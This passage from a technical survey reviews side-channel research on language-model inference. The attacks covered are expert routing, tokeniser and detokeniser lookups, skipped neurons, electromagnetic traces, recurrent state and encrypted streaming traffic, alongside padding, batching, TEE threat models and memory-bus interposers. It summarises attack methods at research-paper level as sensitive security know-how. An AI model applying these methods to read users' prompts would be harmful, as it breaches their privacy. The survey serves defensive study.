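| Form not used in training | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Short free text | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Long free text | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

In the side-channel tests, the spy was another program on the same machine, which had an AMD Threadripper processor, an Nvidia A6000 graphics chip and no TEE. When DeepSeek-V2-Lite ran on the processor, the spy estimated each expert's load from how long that expert kept the caches busy. When the model ran on the graphics chip, the spy read Nvidia's performance counters. Both methods identified the illness in 99.8% of short forms, the study's headline figure. Nearly all the variation in a form with fixed wording comes from the patient's details, so free text is a fairer test of what a typical user would reveal.

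For replies, the spy checked which experts' memory the model had just used. A logistic regression, which Grover and colleagues also used on ReLU's branches, then predicted each token from its experts. It recovered 92.8% of reply tokens on the processor and 82.5% on the graphics chip. Some errors were harmless, like "home mouse" for "house mouse", but the regression also changed the year 1999 to 1989.

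The attack is less accurate when the recovery model's training text differs from the text it has to recover. A model trained only on medical replies recovered 67.8% of tokens correctly in a general text collection, compared with 93.6% when it had trained on text from that collection. Both figures come from tests in which the choices of experts were recorded directly, not inferred by the spy. When four other programs were running the same model, the spy's accuracy in identifying experts fell from 99.2% to 81.8% on the processor and from 94.3% to 68.4% on the graphics chip.

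### Reading prompts inside a confidential virtual machine

The attacks above would not work unchanged on a confidential virtual machine, because it does not share its private memory with other programs. But *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, showed that the host of an Intel TDX machine can get an even cleaner trace.

On TDX, the host can still block a page of the virtual machine's memory and detect when the program tries to use it, much as in the page-fault attacks of 2015. This identifies only the page. Software on the host cannot watch the ciphertext, because the hardware returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read the page. However, the time this failed read takes depends on whether the virtual machine has recently used that 64-byte piece of memory. Hornetz and colleagues combined page blocking with several checks for recent use, including this one, to record which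 64-byte pieces the program accessed.

The attack targeted llama.cpp's tokeniser, which stores its vocabulary in many short lists. A hash function calculates a list number from the text, and the program searches that list until it finds a match. In one of the paper's examples, the program looks for "Hello" in list 2,813, passes the entry for "PAINT" and stops at "Hello". The host sees the addresses of both entries and can tell that the search ended at the second.

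The attacker must first find these entries in memory by sending their own prompts, which took about six hours. The entries then stay in place until the program restarts. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Running the model on a GPU would not prevent the attack, because tokenising normally happens on the CPU.

Hornetz and colleagues ran the victim on an Intel Xeon 6736P and tested 500 one-sentence questions, each processed only once. The raw output also contained fragments that the tokeniser had tried, so they used another language model, GPT-5 nano, to isolate the prompt. For Llama 3.2, the recovered prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals, and 287 were perfect. For Gemma 3, the average was 94.2%, and 316 were perfect.

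A test with 500 invented customer profiles is even more convincing because it did not use a language model to clean up the results. The raw output contained the full card number, expiry date and security code in 79.2% of cases for Llama 3.2 and 93.6% for Gemma 3. The card details were random, so they must have come from the trace.

All these tests assume the attacker has already located the entries correctly. The virtual machine also had only one processor core, and a busy service with many cores might be harder to follow. Hornetz and colleagues recovered only prompts, but they suggest a similar attack would work on replies.

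### Skipping neurons that output zero

Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, also attacked a language model in an Intel TDX virtual machine, and recovered both prompts and replies. They assumed that the service had already fixed the leak in its embedding lookups and that the attacker could not send prompts.

Each layer of a language model contains a step that computes

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

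where aᵢ is the output of neuron i and vᵢ is a long list of weights. If aᵢ is zero, the term aᵢvᵢ is zero as well, and the program can save time by not reading vᵢ. PowerInfer, the software that Jo and colleagues attacked, does this. In most of the models they tested, vᵢ takes up 8 kilobytes, or two pages, so the host can tell from page faults whether the program used a neuron.

The result is a one or a zero for each neuron, like the list Grover and colleagues got from ReLU in 2018. Replacing the branch in ReLU with a conditional move does not prevent this leak, because the program checks afterwards whether to read the weights.

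Watching every neuron in the first layer made the model 33% to 114% slower, which a user might notice. Jo and colleagues therefore looked for the neurons that reveal the most. In theory, 15 bits are enough to tell 32,000 tokens apart, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. A neuron active for half of all tokens provides one bit, while one active for 1.5% of tokens provides about 0.11 bits. They chose neurons one by one, each time adding the one that gave the most new information. Watching 100 neurons slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

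The attacker turns the bits into text by running a copy of the model. The copy ranks the possible next tokens by probability, given the tokens recovered so far. The attacker tries them in that order, calculates which neurons each one would activate, and accepts the first token whose activated neurons match the observed bits.

If the attack monitors too few neurons, several tokens match and it picks the most likely one. With 40 neurons on the model OPT-6.7b, for example, it recovered the date "19 April 1984" in a question as "19 April 2001". With 100 neurons, BLEU scores, where 1 means identical wording, were above 0.95 for all five models and all five text collections.

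The attack still worked when the victim had fine-tuned the model with private data. With 200 neurons monitored, four of the five models scored at least 0.98, and OPT-6.7b reached 0.91 with 400. Moving the most active half of the neurons to a GPU, where the host could not monitor them, protected some models much better than others. OPT-6.7b's score fell to 0.03 even with 400 neurons monitored, while three models still had perfect scores with 50.

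Two of the five models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, rarely produce exact zeros. Jo and colleagues made them skip neurons by setting the smaller half of the outputs to zero, so the results for these two do not apply to their unmodified versions. The attacker also needs the model's weights, which are public for many models but not for most commercial ones.

### Turning tokens back into text

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the earlier attacks on ordinary computers depend on unusual conditions. For example, if the whole model fits on a graphics chip, its embedding table may be there too, where an attacker on the main processor cannot see it. But every chatbot must turn its tokens back into text, and the common programs do this on the main processor.

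The observer is a program without special rights that shares a processor core with the chatbot through hyper-threading. The chatbot does not run in a TEE, and the attack recovers only its replies. The observer detects when the detokeniser starts, then uses Prime+Probe, the technique Yuan and colleagues used on image decoders, to see which of the core's 64 cache sets the chatbot uses.

If each table entry takes up E bytes, token r uses cache set

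⌊(r·E mod 4,096) / 64⌋,

where "mod" gives the remainder after division and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose E is 32. For token 1,000, the remainder of 32,000 is 3,328, and 3,328 / 64 = 52. Token 1,128 also uses set 52, as do many others. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each set corresponds to about 500 of them.

A single noisy trace therefore identified the right token less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues instead sorted the traces into 64 groups and gave each group a symbol. They then trained a language model, Flan-T5-XL, to translate sequences of symbols into text, much like solving a cipher where each symbol can stand for hundreds of words.

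The attacker has to profile the chatbot while it is running, because the table moves when the program restarts. About 250 specially chosen requests, which took six minutes, gave nearly full accuracy. Ordinary conversation worked almost as well but took about 7,650 requests.

Weiss and colleagues tested the attack on Phi-3-mini and Llama 3, using a laptop and a desktop with Intel processors. They used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each recovered reply meant the same as the original. By this measure, the replies matched in 57% to 87% of general conversations and 60% to 93% of medical ones. Llama 3 was harder to attack, probably because its vocabulary is four times as large as Phi-3-mini's.

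These scores are probably too generous. In one example that the judge accepted, the original reply said that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share some symptoms, while the recovered version was about "cyanobacteria and fungi". The attack recovered the structure of the sentence but got both illnesses wrong. The main results also have no prior-only baseline, such as a language model trained on shuffled symbols.

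In most of the tests, the researchers assembled each trace from recordings of individual tokens. They also tried a live attack on OpenClaw, an AI agent, while it was running Phi-3-mini. The attack recovered the meaning of the first 32 tokens in 30% of replies, compared with 62% in the controlled test. On a newer Intel processor, the attack succeeded in controlled tests 38% of the time for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3.

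### Exact recovery and likely text

The six attacks differ in how much of the text comes from the trace.

| Study | Observer | TEE | Text recovered | How the attack fills gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Program on the same computer | None | Prompt and reply | Fine-tuned language models |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Program on the same server | None | Part of the reply | Repeated runs, if possible |
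| Ding and colleagues | Program on the same machine | None | Facts in the prompt, and the reply | Classifiers trained on similar text |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Host | Intel TDX | Prompt | Optional clean-up by a language model |
| Jo and colleagues | Host | Intel TDX | Prompt and reply | The target model's own predictions |
| Weiss and colleagues | Program on the same core | None | Reply | Fine-tuned language model |

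In Hornetz and colleagues' attack, a trace usually identifies each token, so the attacker can recover a card number as easily as a common word. When many tokens fit the same trace, the attack guesses the one that a language model rates most probable, which favors typical text much as the image attacks favored typical faces. Suppose a trace fits both "asthma" and "lupus" after the words "the patient has", and the language model gives them probabilities of 4% and 0.5%. The attack will guess "asthma" every time, which will be right in 0.04 / 0.045, or about 89%, of such cases but wrong for every patient with lupus.

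Statistical recovery tends to work worst on rare names, dates and diagnoses, which are often the most private parts of a text. Average similarity scores can be high even when these details are wrong, because most words in a sentence are easy to predict.

Jo and colleagues' attack falls between these extremes. It also relies on which text is likely, but it checks every guess against the trace, and watching more neurons makes the check stricter. A host can usually watch more neurons if it accepts a larger slowdown, whereas a spy in an ordinary program can watch at most 64 cache sets in the processor core.

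### Hiding the lookups

Hornetz and colleagues tested a data-oblivious table for the tokeniser. It was 52 to 369 times slower than an ordinary table, but a lookup still took only microseconds, much less time than the model needs to process a short prompt.

All entries in the table must be the same size, so making them shorter gives a smaller and faster table but excludes the longest tokens. A 32-byte limit would exclude 3,976 of Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of a large collection of Wikipedia text. The tokeniser can split the excluded tokens into shorter ones.

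Protecting the embedding table may also add little overhead. Reading all 32,000 rows of Llama-2-7B's table would move about 262 megabytes for each token of a reply. Generating a token already requires reading nearly all of the model's seven billion weights, or about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so as a rough estimate, reading the full table would increase the data read by only about 2%. A larger vocabulary would increase the overhead.

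Weiss and colleagues suggest protecting the detokeniser by moving its table entries around while the program runs, or by restarting the program regularly. Both force the attacker to profile the chatbot again, which can take as little as six minutes. Switching off hyper-threading would stop their attack completely, but they cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%, and a malicious host would still have other ways to watch memory. An oblivious table would protect against both their attack and a malicious host, though they did not test one.

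### Why hiding skipped work makes it pointless

Expert routing and skipped neurons are harder to hide because they save time by skipping reads and computations. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and a token activates 1,000 of them. The program is faster because it reads 1,000 lists of weights instead of 10,000, but the host can see which 1,000 it reads. Reading all 10,000 would hide which neurons were activated but remove the entire saving.

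Jo and colleagues say that switching off this optimisation loses a speed-up of up to two times. They also suggest oblivious RAM, which hides the choice by constantly moving data around. In the example, this would be faster than reading everything only if it made fewer than ten real memory accesses for each one the program needs. An option with less overhead is to store the weights in a random order in an encrypted file, but an attacker who can send prompts could work out the order by watching the results.

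The same conflict applies to experts. Running all 64 experts for every token would reveal nothing through routing, but it would undo DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 85% reduction in computation. Always running the same six would be fast, but the model would lose most of what it had learned because the other 58 would never run.

Ding and colleagues proposed several compromises but did not test them. One is to run the chosen experts in a random order. This should make it harder to estimate how many prompt tokens each expert received, since the spy identifies experts partly by their order. It would do little to protect replies, where the spy identifies experts by their memory addresses. Adding noise to the router, or training experts to be less specialised, would reduce the leak but make the model less accurate or less efficient.

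## 2024 to 2026: language models leak through electromagnetic signals and encrypted traffic

Since 2024, researchers have recovered parts of prompts and replies from electromagnetic signals and encrypted network traffic. Unlike the attacks on embedding tables and tokenisers, these attacks don't require running a program on the victim's machine or controlling its host. An electromagnetic probe has to be near the machine, but an eavesdropper on the network does not.

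### From hidden state to word

When a language model has read the text so far, it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Its last step multiplies h by a large table W to get a score for every token:

z = Wh.

W has one row per token. The program scores each token by multiplying each number in the token's row by the matching number in h and adding the results. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the rows are (3, 0) for "flu", (1, 5) for "cancer" and (0, 2) for "the". The scores are 6, 7 and 2, so "cancer" is the most likely next word.

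In Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters, h has 2,048 numbers and W has 128,256 rows, so multiplying them takes about 263 million multiplications. The program performs them all in the same order for every token, so the memory addresses it uses don't depend on the word. The electromagnetic field still varies with the numbers being multiplied, as it did in the attacks on image networks.

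In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues measured this step on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with a magnetic probe on the underside of its circuit board. The device had no TEE. The paper describes three attacks.

### Fifty words, then the whole vocabulary

In the first attack, the model repeated one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "HIV". The main dataset has 120,750 traces, or 2,415 per word. Alhalawani and colleagues turned the traces into spectrograms and trained an image classifier on them. It identified the right word in 97.2% of new traces, compared with 2% for guessing. Networks given the raw traces scored 5% to 7%. With 250 traces per word, the classifier still reached 89%.

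This classifier can only output one of its 50 words. When it received traces of other medical terms, it often predicted a wrong word with high confidence.

The second attack removes this restriction by estimating the hidden state. The attacker multiplies the estimate by W, which is public for this model, and ranks all 128,256 tokens by the resulting scores. For the 50 profiled words, the right token ranked first in 94.3% of traces.

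This result is a limited advance because the main dataset contains only 50 different hidden states. Every trace in it came from the same sentence with one word changed, and a given sentence always produces the same hidden state. A recovery model could therefore do well by identifying the word and returning the state it had memorised.

Alhalawani and colleagues also tested 25 words left out of training, which is a much better test. Their first version ranked the right token in the top 100 for only 11.8% of traces. Hidden states for different words have a lot in common, so they subtracted the average state and trained their model to predict the remainder. They also scored its guesses against the whole vocabulary during training. These changes raised the figure to 67%, with a median rank of 54.

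A random ranking would put the right token in the top 100 less than 0.1% of the time, so the attack narrows the candidates considerably. But the final version never put an unseen word in the top five. A model that had only learned to rank health words highly would also place some of the 25 near the top, and the study does not report results for a fixed list of such words.

### How much of the prompt comes from the template

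The third attack turns the estimated hidden state back into a prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues ran about 2.7 million prompts through the public model, recorded the hidden states, and trained a second language model to reconstruct the prompts from them. None of this required electromagnetic measurements. They then gave the second model hidden states estimated from electromagnetic traces. Over 1,024 test prompts, the reconstructions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.82, where 1 means the same meaning, and 88.7% contained the right keyword.

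These test prompts all had the form "Say the words 'hello ___' and nothing else, with no punctuation," so only one of the 11 words changed between prompts. For the keyword "coping", the attack produced "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words." An attack that did not use the trace and always produced this sentence would still get the instruction right every time and only the keyword wrong.

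Similarity scores can stay fairly high even when a keyword is wrong. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from an attack on network traffic. A sentence about the effect of alcohol on liver function scored 0.66 against one about its effect on sleep patterns. A sentence about qualifying for a career option scored 0.80 against one about preparing for a career change. The two studies may have used different similarity models, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the template probably explains most of the 0.82. Alhalawani and colleagues do not report the score of a fixed answer, which would show whether it does.

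The training prompts excluded the test template, but 136,000 of them were built from other templates with a slot for a word, so the model had many similar instructions to learn from. The test template also appeared throughout the main training data of the model that estimates hidden states from traces. That model could therefore add the template's effect from memory, whatever the victim had typed.

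The 88.7% is better evidence of a leak, but the keyword was also the word the model was about to write, so this result mostly repeats the second attack. A model answering a patient's question about a rash will not usually repeat the question word for word. The hidden state carries some information about the prompt, since states for different words were more alike when the template was the same (0.71 versus 0.60). Nobody has yet shown that a probe can extract enough of this information to reconstruct an ordinary question.

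The measurements also took place under favourable conditions. The processor ran at a fixed 1.5 gigahertz, the program sent a signal when the final step began, and the keyword was always the second word of the reply. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find the right moment by matching patterns in the trace and could profile the device over several sessions to cope with changing conditions.

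A TEE would not block the probe, because the processor still multiplies unencrypted numbers. But the attack would be harder on a server, where many cores work at once and the operator can keep strangers away. Masking should work fairly well for this step, since z = Wh is linear and avoids the difficulty that ReLU causes. The program would also have to mask h before the step.

### Private facts in a recurrent state

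Most language models store separate data for every token they have read, so their memory use grows with the conversation. Some newer models replace part of this data with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that every token updates. Real models learn what to keep, but in a much simplified version, the new state is 0.9 times the old one plus the new token's contribution, so 35% of a contribution remains after ten more tokens.

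In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether private facts stay in a model's recurrent state and whether an observer can extract them. They used invented people and recovered labels, such as a person's age or which of four conditions the person had, rather than text.

| What the observer measures | What the attack recovers | Result | Comparison |
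|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% of the numbers in the state, reduced to their Hamming weights | One of four private conditions | 84% and 89% correct in two runs | 25% for guessing |
| Power used by an FPGA while it reads the state | One of four private conditions | 51 of 64 people | 11 of 64 with public data in place of the private state |
| Power used by a whole Nvidia A100 chip | Age | Wrong by 7.8 years on average | 11.3 years for always guessing the median |

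The attack in the first row requires direct access to part of the state, for example while a service moves it between machines, so it is not a physical attack. It does show that private facts can last through many turns of conversation. After 24 turns about public topics, the recovery model still identified the condition for 42% of people, compared with 21% when the researchers had replaced the original condition.

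In the FPGA test, the chip did the same operations in the same order for everyone, but the power trace still revealed the condition. The test setup was very different from a real chatbot. The chip computed only one part of the model, at 10 megahertz, and repeated every step 64 times in each run. Each test recording was an average of 25 runs.

The A100 test used a mixture-of-experts model. The recurrent state influences which experts the model chooses, even when the new text is public, and using more experts takes longer. The observer could tell when the work finished because the chip's total power fell. An unprivileged account could read this total while the victim used a separate partition of the chip.

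This attack needed about 320 seconds of measurements per person, during which the model had to process public text repeatedly using the victim's saved state. In a more realistic version, a single account both sent these requests and read the power consumption, and the average error rose to 9.6 years. The service had to let that account continue other people's sessions, which a well-designed service would not do. None of the tests used a TEE. Fu and colleagues recommend protecting the state as carefully as the prompt and clearing it at the end of each session.

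### What encryption leaves visible

Chatbots usually send a reply while they are still writing it, one or a few tokens at a time. This is called streaming. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of each message but usually not its length:

encrypted size = original size + a constant.

Suppose the constant is 100 bytes and the reply is "I have an itchy rash." Most tokens include the space before the word, so the six tokens have 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1 characters. The eavesdropper sees messages of 101, 105, 103, 106, 105 and 101 bytes and subtracts 100 from each. Some services used to resend the whole reply so far with each new token. For those services, the eavesdropper subtracts each message's size from the size of the next message.

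The timing also leaks information. To save time, many services predict several tokens at once and keep those that match the full model's output. Predictable text therefore tends to arrive in larger bursts than less predictable text.

An enclave does not change any of this, because its encrypted replies still pass through the host and the network. To hide the sizes from the host, a service has to disguise them inside the enclave.

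### Rebuilding replies from token lengths

The lengths alone leave many possibilities. Weiss and colleagues (2024) give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes at least 796,400 possible sentences.

They therefore trained a language model to translate lengths into text. One version reconstructs the first sentence of a reply. A second reconstructs each later sentence, using its lengths and the text recovered for the previous one. The training data came from about 570,000 conversations with GPT-4, so the model also learned how GPT-4 likes to phrase things. These are the results for 10,000 other replies:

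| Part of the reply | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.9 | Every character correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The 55% and 29% apply only to first sentences, although the paper's abstract reports them as shares of responses. First sentences are easier to infer because chatbots often begin with a stock phrase, such as a warning that they have no personal experience.

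Weiss and colleagues count a reconstruction as a success if its similarity to the original is above 0.5, because the topic is then usually right. One reconstruction that met this standard replaced foods that help "mental focus and productivity" with foods that help "weight loss and inflammation". As with the detokeniser attack, a sentence's structure is easier to recover than its private details.

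The attack depended heavily on training data in GPT-4's style. A version trained on ordinary web text succeeded for only 5% of first sentences. The study has no baseline trained on GPT-4's replies with shuffled lengths, so it is unclear how much of the 54.5% comes from style alone. Style alone is a weaker explanation for the exact matches, particularly on topics missing from the training data. In one case, the model perfectly recovered a sentence about the effect of Greece's economic crisis on small businesses.

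On real traffic without delays, the attack found the topic of 38% of first sentences from ChatGPT in a browser and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot. It found the topic of only 18% from OpenAI's developer API, which sent tokens in pairs.

### Picking out one topic

An eavesdropper may only need to know a conversation's topic, not its text. A government, for instance, might want to know who asks about a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether a classifier could detect a target topic from packet sizes and times in conversations with 28 commercial models. The topic was whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of this question, asked each one 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

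A classifier's recall is the share of target conversations that it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. McDonald and Bar Or scored each attack by its average precision over all levels of recall. The best attack scored above 97% against 17 of the 28 models, 82% to 84% against Google's Gemini models, and 71% to 78% against Amazon's Nova models. For most models, packet sizes were much more useful than timing.

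The target topic was very narrow. All 100 versions of the question ask nearly the same thing, so a model gives similar answers to all of them. The unrelated questions were about subjects such as rainbows and job interviews. A real censor would look for a broader topic and have to separate it from related questions, such as ones about tax law.

### Why rare topics cause false alarms

Precision also depends on how rare the topic is. If r is the recall, f is the share of unrelated conversations that set off a false alarm, and there are N unrelated conversations for each target, then

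precision = r / (r + f · N).

With a recall of 50%, this gives:

| Unrelated conversations per target | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 33% |

If only one conversation in about 10,000 is on the topic, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate is wrong in 199 of every 200 alarms, even though it looks excellent in a test with equal numbers of conversations on and off the topic.

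McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this last case and report 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 models, but the test was too small to support that figure. For four of these models, the projected precision drops to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce this number, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) is 10.5%. The tests therefore probably contained about that many unrelated questions, and the 100% figure means that none of them set off an alarm.

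Even with no false alarms among 2,343 questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At that rate and a recall of 20%, the precision would be only 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively. An eavesdropper could do better by watching the same person for weeks, because repeated alarms are less likely to be accidental.

### Padding and batching

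Providers have mainly used two defences, padding and batching. Padding adds random characters to each message before encryption. Batching sends several tokens together, so tokens of 5, 3, 6 and 5 characters become one message of 19 characters.

Cloudflare added random padding in 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, before publishing their results. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not answer.

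Some information still leaks despite random padding. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 15 characters to each token, and a reply has 200 tokens totaling 900 characters. The padding hides the length of a single token quite well, but over 200 tokens the random additions partly cancel out, so the eavesdropper can estimate the total length with a standard error of about 65 characters. The padding also leaves the number and timing of messages unchanged.

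In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, padding lowered the attack's score on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Batching five tokens lowered the score on OpenAI's version from 98.2% to 94.8%, but batching worked much better on most other models. Inserting fake messages had a similar effect and made the traffic two to three times as large.

Small reductions like these matter when the topic is rare, because even a few extra false alarms can greatly lower the attack's precision. In the main tests, the attack on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, but its projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

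### Apps that undo the protection

Many companies build chatbots on another company's model, and the model provider's defences may not protect the people who use them. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, combined batching with padding. But common tools for building chatbots pass tokens on to the user one at a time, even if the tokens arrived in padded or batched messages.

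They tested how well an eavesdropper could tell which of ten topics a medical conversation was about:

| Service | Tokens per message to the user | Accuracy from burst sizes alone | Accuracy with text lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | One | 73.3% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek's developer interface | One to three | 72.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o's developer interface | Usually two | 11.0% | 73.0% |
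| A chatbot built on GPT-4o | One | 11.2% | 92.0% |

Inferences from GPT-4o's bursts were barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time. The model's batching also reduced what the lengths revealed, but the chatbot built on it undid most of this benefit.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover whole conversations. Their attack looks up recorded conversations with traces similar to the victim's and has a language model write text that fits the victim's trace. It sends these guesses to the same service and keeps the ones whose traces are closest to the victim's. The researchers report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. The medical prompts all asked which disease on a list matched a patient's symptoms, so the shared template probably raised this figure too.

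### Hiding both size and timing

If a defence hides only one feature of encrypted traffic, such as packet sizes, an attacker can still use others, such as timing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten models on their own server. Using only the encrypted traffic from the replies, a classifier identified which of six kinds of task a new prompt contained, such as writing code or summarising a text, 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Accuracy was still 59.0% without packet sizes and 60.1% without timing.

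The conditions were easier than on the open internet, because every prompt belonged to one of the six kinds and there were only 60 different prompts. Pouryousef and colleagues also found that request size alone gave 51.7% accuracy, because some kinds of prompt are longer than others. A service that pads only its replies would still expose the size of the request.

The same problem occurs in web browsing. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), attackers used timing to break a defence based on fixed packet lengths, and packet size and direction to break one based on random delays.

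The strongest defence is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, with dummy packets when there is nothing to send. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that this requires more than 100% extra bandwidth for web traffic, and cites a related defence that increased delays by 78%.

Chatbots have an advantage here because text is small. A 200-byte packet every 50 milliseconds adds up to 120 kilobytes in 30 seconds, less than many photographs. The eavesdropper would still see when the packets stopped, so the service would have to keep sending dummy packets until a fixed time or pad the total to one of a few standard sizes. It could also send the whole reply at once, padded to a standard size, but users couldn't start reading until the model had finished writing.

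## 2024 to 2026: what chip makers and private AI services do about the leaks

Chip makers have closed some of these leaks in hardware, but they leave most side channels for software developers to address and treat many attacks that need physical access to the machine as out of scope. Companies that offer private AI services make the stronger promise that even the company running the servers cannot read users' messages, although that company controls the host software and the building where the servers are kept.

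### What AMD and Intel promise

AMD set out its threat model for SEV-SNP in a 2020 white paper. Customers have to trust AMD's chip, its built-in security processor and the software inside their own virtual machine. Everything else may be malicious, including the hypervisor, the device drivers and other customers' virtual machines, and these may all work together. Earlier versions of SEV assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious.

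Under this model, the host should not be able to read a virtual machine's private memory in plaintext or alter it unnoticed. AMD does not promise that the machine will run, since the host can always switch it off.

AMD's hardware does not specifically prevent side-channel attacks on structures such as caches. AMD leaves this to developers and gives cryptographic libraries as an example of code that needs special care. SEV-SNP also had no protection against "fingerprinting", in which an observer uses memory access patterns or performance counters to work out which program is running. AMD considered this less serious because a customer's data is usually more sensitive than the choice of program.

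That distinction doesn't hold for AI models, because memory access patterns can also reveal the class of an image or the text of a prompt.

AMD kept to its position in May 2026, when it responded to an attack in which a malicious hypervisor used features meant for sharing cache and memory bandwidth among customers. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) classes the attack as out of scope and again recommends constant-time algorithms. These are practical for a tokeniser, but much less so for a model that saves time by skipping neurons.

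Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* describes a similar main goal for TDX, which is to remove the virtual machine's need to trust the host. But the host still manages the virtual machine's memory and disk, which is enough for some attacks.

Jo and colleagues recovered prompts and replies from a TDX machine, assuming only the software attacker that TDX is meant to withstand. They located each neuron's weights in memory by watching which parts of the disk the virtual machine requested and which new memory pages it then used. Page faults later showed which of these weights the model read. The attack did not require the host to decrypt anything or anyone to open the server.

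Outside reviews of TDX can find other kinds of flaw. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Google with Intel's help, including access to source code. The review covered new features such as moving a running virtual machine between computers. Fixing bugs in this code would not remove the page-fault channel, which exists because the host has to manage memory.

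### SGX after the move to larger machines

Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors in 2021, starting with the 11th-generation Core range, but kept it on Xeon server processors. Intel (2026) still lists SGX for isolating applications, alongside TDX for isolating virtual machines. Research on SGX therefore still applies to current Intel server processors.

Confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs in TEEs, is spreading. A 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC found that 18% of organisations already used it in production and another 57% were testing it (cited in Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets*). These figures cover all uses, not just AI.

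The move to servers also weakened the memory encryption. According to Kisand and Randmets, older SGX processors detected when someone altered encrypted memory or put back an old copy, and then stopped until the computer was restarted. Newer processors have no hardware protection against putting back an old copy. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel changed the design to increase the memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A large language model would not fit within the old limit, but the new design made it easier to attack the wiring between the processor and its memory.

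### Three attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University.

| Attack | Affected servers | Cost of the equipment | What the attackers obtained |
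|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers, including third-generation Intel Xeon | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Newer Intel Xeon servers and AMD servers with Zen 5 processors | Under $1,000 | Keys for forging SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

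Battering RAM uses an interposer to interfere with the signals on the memory bus. According to KU Leuven, the interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory, so an attacker can use an address they are allowed to access to reach memory that should be out of bounds. On Intel's SGX, this let the researchers read and write protected memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges that a similar method could compromise the secrecy and integrity of data on SEV-SNP.

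WireTap only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that anyone can build the device from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers slowed the traffic enough to record it and extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the faster memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of the equipment for this at about $170,000. They instead used an outdated logic analyser, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their device could observe only one of a server's many memory channels, so they changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also used page faults to control when the enclave ran.

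They were after the key that vouches for a machine's attestations. In the type of signature Intel uses, the signer calculates

s = (z + r·d) / k,

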